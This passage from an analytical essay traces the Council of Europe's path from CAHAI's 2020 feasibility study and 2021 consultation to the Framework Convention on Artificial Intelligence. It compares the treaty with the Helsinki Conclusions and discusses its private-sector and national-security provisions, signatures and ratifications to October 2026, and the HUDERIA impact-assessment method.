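CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020, at an online meeting of more than 200 members, participants and observers, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*. The study (Council of Europe, *Feasibility Study*, 2020) relies heavily on the mappings. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had laws on specific AI systems, for example on testing self-driving cars. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, had reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI and found that they broadly agreed on principles but disagreed sharply about how to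 apply them. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to audit or something else.

CAHAI concluded that AI was already subject to law, because human rights treaties apply whatever the technology, but that the law had gaps. It found gaps in both applicability and enforceability, which were raised as questions in point 12 of the Conclusions.

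Discrimination law typically protects people on grounds such as gender or ethnicity. Software can sort customers into new groups that do not correlate with any protected ground, and then consistently charge one group more. This may be unfair, but the law may not cover it. In other cases the law does apply, but the system is so complex and opaque that victims have almost no chance of noticing the discrimination or proving it in court.

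The modernised Convention 108, which was not yet in force, would not have closed these gaps. It applies only to personal data, and its protection against automated decisions covers only decisions made without human involvement. A person could lose that protection if an official glanced at the result for a few seconds, under pressure and without the relevant information.

CAHAI also found that no existing instrument explicitly secured several principles it considered essential, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability. It wanted to spell out what general rights mean for AI. The right to a fair trial, for example, could include a right to examine and challenge evidence that an AI system has produced. The ban on discrimination could include a duty on developers to look for unjust bias and reduce it. A person can go to court over a breach of their own rights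 but has far fewer ways to challenge harm to democracy, such as damage to elections or institutions. CAHAI also argued that unclear and differing rules could discourage useful innovation and hamper cross-border trade.

The argument that existing law leaves gaps rests mainly on legal analysis. The European Court of Human Rights had no case law specifically on AI yet, and CAHAI knew of no relevant case pending, so it could not point to a judgment in which the European Convention had proved inadequate. CAHAI also accepted that the Court might interpret existing rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, to cover some of the new problems. But it argued that new written rights would not depend on a suitable case reaching the Court, and would spare the Court criticism for reading too much into the Convention.

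CAHAI then compared the forms a legal framework could take. A protocol to the European Convention would affirm states' commitment most strongly, but it is poorly suited to detailed requirements and would add technical questions to an overburdened court's work. Amending Convention 108 or the Budapest Convention would use existing supervisory networks. But each convention covers only part of the subject, and states had only just revised Convention 108. Soft law is quick to adopt and easy to change, but nobody can enforce it. CAHAI also considered practical support, such as a common model for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights.

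That left a new treaty, either a convention or a framework convention. A convention typically creates fairly specific rights and obligations. A framework convention is more general, and people could not rely on it directly in court until their state had passed further legislation. But CAHAI thought it might be premature to draft detailed obligations for AI, because states might refuse to sign a rigid text and strict rules could hold back research. With a framework convention, states could agree on general principles first and add protocols later. Under either form, a government could vote for the treaty and sign it but never ratify it, and so never be bound by it.

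The final recommendation was to combine binding and non-binding instruments. A convention or framework convention would contain the common principles, and further texts would deal with particular sectors. CAHAI asked the ministers to let it work out the elements of a framework that "could include a binding legal instrument". On the Helsinki dispute over codes of ethics, the committee said plainly that self-regulation could complement states' duties under the European Convention but could not replace them, much as Kaye had argued.

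### The consultation and the "possible elements"

CAHAI consulted institutions and organisations, but not individuals, from 30 March to 9 May 2021. It received 260 responses to its questionnaire, 234 of them from Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). Civil society groups sent 31 per cent of the responses, governments and public administrations 28 per cent, academics 20 per cent and private business 19 per cent.

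The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, published the main results in *AI policy, message delivered* (2021). Three quarters of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies prevents rights violations more efficiently than government regulation. Fifty-five per cent wanted a full ban on systems proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy, and 53 per cent wanted to prohibit facial recognition in public spaces. Even for systems with a low probability of low risks, 58 per cent preferred regulation by law.

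These figures describe only the organisations that chose to reply, and ECNL credits civil society's own awareness-raising for its large share. Both accounts also overstate the support for some answers. ECNL calls support for the ban "overwhelming", though it was 55 per cent. The Council of Europe reports that a "vast majority" preferred a simple, technologically neutral definition of AI, but the figure was 48.5 per cent. The answers went to CAHAI's Legal Frameworks Group as a "non-binding support tool", according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*.

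CAHAI adopted its last paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), at its final meeting, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The committee was much less hesitant about the framework's form than it had been the previous year. It now considered that the framework should be "a legally binding transversal instrument" that covered AI in every sector and applied to both public and private bodies. It also wanted states outside Europe to be able to join easily, as many had joined Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention.

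The amount of regulation would depend on risk. An initial review would show whether a system needed a full assessment of its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States would sort systems into categories such as low, high and unacceptable risk, and could suspend or ban those in the last category. CAHAI singled out social scoring that decides who gets essential services, and some systems that use biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions, especially if they lead to mass surveillance. But CAHAI would allow a ban only if no other feasible measure was equally effective, and states would have to be able to lift it if the risk fell.

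Under the paper's proposals, the agency would have to tell the man in the earlier example, who lost his disability benefit, what part the software had played in the decision, and he could demand that a human review it. Both rights would give way to overriding legitimate interests, which the paper does not define. CAHAI also wanted an effective remedy before a national authority, protection for whistle-blowers and independent national supervisors with enough staff and money. Where feasible, it favoured giving individuals some rights directly as well as placing duties on states. This approach is closer to the ordinary convention described in the feasibility study than to a framework convention.

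CAHAI left open how far a treaty should cover security. The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence, so the committee left that out, but it thought national security and technology with both civilian and military uses needed further consideration. The Deputies put the paper on their agenda for 16 February 2022, by which time CAHAI's mandate had ended.

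## From CAHAI to the Framework Convention

CAHAI had recommended a treaty but had no authority to negotiate one. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which replaced it in 2022, had that authority and met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. The Committee of Ministers wanted common principles that would apply in every sector and be "conducive to innovation". Further texts on particular sectors could follow.

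### Who negotiated

All 46 member states took part, along with eleven non-member states. Seven of these were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru and Uruguay), and the other four were Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the European Union. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the EU delegation included staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Another 68 people from civil society, universities and industry attended as observers.

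The observers were not admitted to the most important meetings. Ævarsdóttir (2024) explains in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a drafting group open only to potential parties met before each plenary. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, could not attend the group's meetings either. She writes that the group settled some of the final compromises too late for the plenary to debate them meaningfully. Kleijssen, who had promised a "multi-stakeholder approach" in Helsinki and had since left the Council of Europe, also criticised how the negotiations had gone.

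CAI sent its draft on 15 March 2024 to the Committee of Ministers, which passed it to the Assembly five days later. The Assembly adopted its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), on 18 April, by 66 votes to none according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. None of the eleven amendments that Ævarsdóttir's committee had proposed for the opinion is in the treaty. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text in Strasbourg on 17 May. It opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* had announced.

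### The Conclusions and the treaty compared

The article numbers below refer to the certified text of the treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024).

| Subject | Conclusions | Framework Convention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Points 4 and 9: assess risks during development and use | Article 16: identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and document them | Binding and more detailed |
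| Oversight bodies | Point 6: supervision "must" be in place | Articles 8 and 26: independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources | Binding and stronger |
| Human review | Point 9: a human reviewer should be able to scrutinise automated processes | Not mentioned; Article 15(1) requires "effective procedural guarantees" | Weaker |
| Transparency | Point 9: "crucial" | Articles 8, 14(2) and 15(2): adequate transparency, information for contesting decisions, notice that one is dealing with a machine | Binding, with many qualifications |
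| Remedies | Point 9: for alleged violations, in the public and private sectors | Article 14: for violations, so far as a state's international obligations already require remedies | Binding but narrower |
| Non-discrimination | Point 8: prevent discrimination, inequality and bias | Articles 10 and 17; Article 18 on children and people with disabilities | Binding, largely through existing law |
| Courts and democratic processes | Point 10: law under human control, equality before the law | Article 5: judicial independence, access to justice, fair public debate | Binding and broader, but without human control of the law |
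| Public literacy | Point 7: skills, information and open debate | Articles 19 and 20: public consultation, digital literacy and skills | Binding, but mostly a duty to encourage |
| Existing human rights duties | Point 11: comply with existing instruments | Articles 4 and 21: keep AI consistent with those duties, which the treaty does not reduce | Much the same |

Unlike most of the Conclusions, the treaty makes clear who has to act. Nearly every article begins with "Each Party shall", so the duties fall on states that ratify. But the duties are loose. A state usually has to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, existing laws may be enough and administrative measures can also count. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. In principle, a state with good data protection, equality and administrative law could ratify and change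 very little.

The treaty would do more than the Conclusions for the man who lost his disability benefit because of an incomplete database. The agency is a public authority, so the treaty applies in full to it and to any supplier acting on its behalf. Under Article 14, the state must ensure that information about the system is documented and, "where appropriate and applicable", given to him. The information must be sufficient for him to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". He must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

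All this applies only if the system could significantly affect human rights, and each state decides what counts as significant. If the agency used a fixed formula written entirely by people, the treaty would probably not apply. Article 2 covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the drafters meant to distinguish these from simpler, rule-based software. The Conclusions had left open whether such software was included.

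The clearest loss is human review, which CAHAI had wanted people to be able to demand and which the public drafts of January and December 2023 still mentioned. In the final version it appears only in the non-binding explanatory report, as an example of what procedural guarantees should include. Mijatović, still Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked the negotiators in March 2024 to protect a right to human review explicitly, and Ævarsdóttir's committee tried to restore the wording. The drafters also removed articles on whistle-blowers and on health and the environment, though the preamble and Article 19 still mention the environment.

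The treaty also covers subjects missing from the Conclusions. Article 11 protects privacy and personal data. Article 8 extends transparency to the identification of AI-generated content, a much smaller concern in 2019. Article 13 encourages states to set up controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. Parties must report on their compliance to a Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that.

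The treaty bans no uses of AI. Article 16(4) only requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EDPS objected to the lack of "red lines", and Amnesty International asked for them on public facial recognition and predictive policing. Ævarsdóttir thought Article 16(4) left states too much leeway, and her committee wanted states to set up mechanisms for banning or limiting such uses. Even this weak duty is a small advance on the Conclusions, which did not mention bans.

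Critics also objected to the treaty's wording. The EDPS warned that its general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply it differently. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) complained about phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate". Article 5, for instance, requires states to "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, whereas Article 4 requires them to "ensure" consistency with human rights. Ævarsdóttir saw no reason for the difference. She accepted that states with different legal traditions needed some flexibility, but not that a framework convention had to leave out individual rights. The Council of Europe's own framework convention on national minorities includes such rights.

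The overlap in the table does not show that the treaty was based on the Conclusions. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles that also called for transparency, accountability, fairness and respect for human rights. The treaty's definition of AI comes from the OECD, and the explanatory report lists the OECD principles among the texts the negotiators took into account. The list also includes the Committee of Ministers' declaration of 13 February 2019, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's AI Act, but not the Helsinki Conclusions.

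The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems, which is on the list, may be an indirect link. McNamee, the Helsinki conference's rapporteur, was helping to draft it at the time. But ideas could have passed from the draft recommendation to the Conclusions as easily as the other way.

### Private companies

Point 9 of the Conclusions called for remedies in "public and private remits". The treaty treats the two sectors differently. Under Article 3(1)(b), every party must address the risks that arise when companies use AI on their own account, but it may choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

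Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures. If a bank's software refused someone a loan on discriminatory grounds, Norway, once it is a party, would have to make sure that the applicant could get information and complain, provided the system significantly affects human rights. Ukraine would still have to address the risk of discrimination, but the treaty would not require it to give the applicant the same information or route of complaint. Ukraine's other laws and the European Convention on Human Rights might still help the applicant.

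The choice was a late compromise. The draft the Council of Europe (2023) published that December still contained several options. One, which Ævarsdóttir preferred, covered companies and public authorities equally. The others set a lighter duty for companies because some states would not accept equal coverage. Before the last plenary, negotiators added versions in which the treaty would cover companies unless a state opted out. Ævarsdóttir could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, since full coverage would then have been the default, whereas the final text has no default.

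Ævarsdóttir does not name the states that resisted. The United States was probably one of them, judging by an open letter to its Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. The signatories argued that if his department was worried about American law, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

The drafters defend the arrangement in the explanatory report. They write that states have a binding duty to address risks from companies, and that "addressing" a risk means more than acknowledging it. But states do not always need new legislation, and may use administrative or voluntary measures. The drafters expect states that choose this route to change their approach as their regulation of the private sector develops. As part of the compromise, states must also report on what they do about companies.

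Many observers did not accept these reasons. Civil society groups said in an open letter of March 2024 that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". ENNHRI saw "an important protection gap", since private firms develop and run many AI systems. The EDPS wrote that a treaty limited to public authorities would contradict its own purpose, because the ministers had asked for one that applied across sectors. The open letter and the EDPS's statement came before the final text, which does not leave companies out altogether, so their criticism applies to that text only in part.

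Ævarsdóttir's committee, which did have the final text, still called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It also pointed out that states already have duties to protect people from abuses by private actors under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Ævarsdóttir proposed no amendment on this point because she thought reopening the negotiations was unrealistic. She instead asked member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. After the treaty's adoption, the Forum on Information and Democracy made the same request to signatories in *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024).

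The compromise partly revives the old dispute about codes of ethics, because a state can now sign a binding treaty and still use voluntary measures to meet its duty regarding private companies. This matters less in Europe, where the European Convention on Human Rights still applies, than in countries outside that convention, such as the United States. CAHAI had wanted a treaty that covered companies and was easy for non-European states to join. The negotiators could not fully achieve both, so they gave up some of the coverage of companies to keep those states in.

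### National security and defence

The Conclusions made no exception for national security. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely.

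An intelligence service might, for example, run facial recognition on footage of a demonstration. If the state treats this as a matter of national security, the treaty does not require it to assess the risks to the demonstrators, inform them or provide independent oversight. In a Council of Europe member state, the European Convention on Human Rights still requires the surveillance to have a legal basis and to be necessary and proportionate, but demonstrators who never learn of it will find it hard to complain. The treaty does apply when ordinary police search the same footage for a thief.

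The drafters rely on the Council of Europe's Statute to exclude defence, as CAHAI had. They mainly argue that the national security exemption is limited, because other human rights treaties already apply and systems with both security and civilian uses remain covered when the purpose is civilian. That may make the exemption tolerable, but it doesn't explain why it was needed. Governments probably did not want a new treaty to apply to their intelligence services.

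Ævarsdóttir was less willing to compromise on national security than on companies. She pointed out that the Statute does not exclude it and that the modernised Convention 108 applies to it with exceptions, and she argued that human rights treaties can apply to military activities. Her committee proposed that states could restrict the treaty only where AI activities were "necessary" to protect security or defence, so a government would have had to justify the restriction. The final text requires only that the activity be "related" to security, and it imposes no duty to report on the use of the exemption. The civil society letter also rejected blanket exemptions, and ENNHRI warned about surveillance.

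Ævarsdóttir's argument seems stronger, at least for member states. They already have to justify security measures under the European Convention, so a necessity test would not have been new to them.

### Signatures, ratifications and HUDERIA

The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. It can enter into force no sooner than three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in a Dutch government treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

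Ten of the treaty's 21 signatories signed on the first day, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Albania, the most recent, signed in June 2026. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty have not signed, including Australia and Mexico.

No EU member state has signed in its own name, including Finland, which hosted the 2019 conference. The EU joined on its own behalf because its AI Act already harmonises the rules across the Union, and under EU law the agreements it concludes bind its members. But the EU does not count as a member state of the Council of Europe. Unless EU countries also join individually, the three member state ratifications will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

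The EU signed the treaty in 2024 and ratified it 20 months later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June, began the process of concluding the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Although the article's title refers to signature, the vote cleared the way for ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, during the foreign ministers' session in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

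When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies through the AI Act. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had made declarations about companies by October 2026. The others can still do so when they ratify. Ukraine's choice shows that the Assembly cannot count on every member state to apply the treaty in full to companies.

Article 16 requires risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. After the negotiations, CAI worked on HUDERIA, a risk and impact assessment method for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAI adopted the general methodology in November 2024 and planned more detailed tools. HUDERIA is guidance, so a state that ratifies the treaty may use another method.

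HUDERIA has four parts. The benefits agency would first examine the software and its setting to see where harm might arise and whether a fuller assessment was needed. It would then consult people likely to be affected, such as claimants with disabilities, who might well point out that private physiotherapists' notes never reach the database. Next, it would judge how serious and how likely each harm was, and finally it would draw up a plan to prevent or reduce it. Governments and companies can already use HUDERIA, since it does not depend on the treaty being in force.
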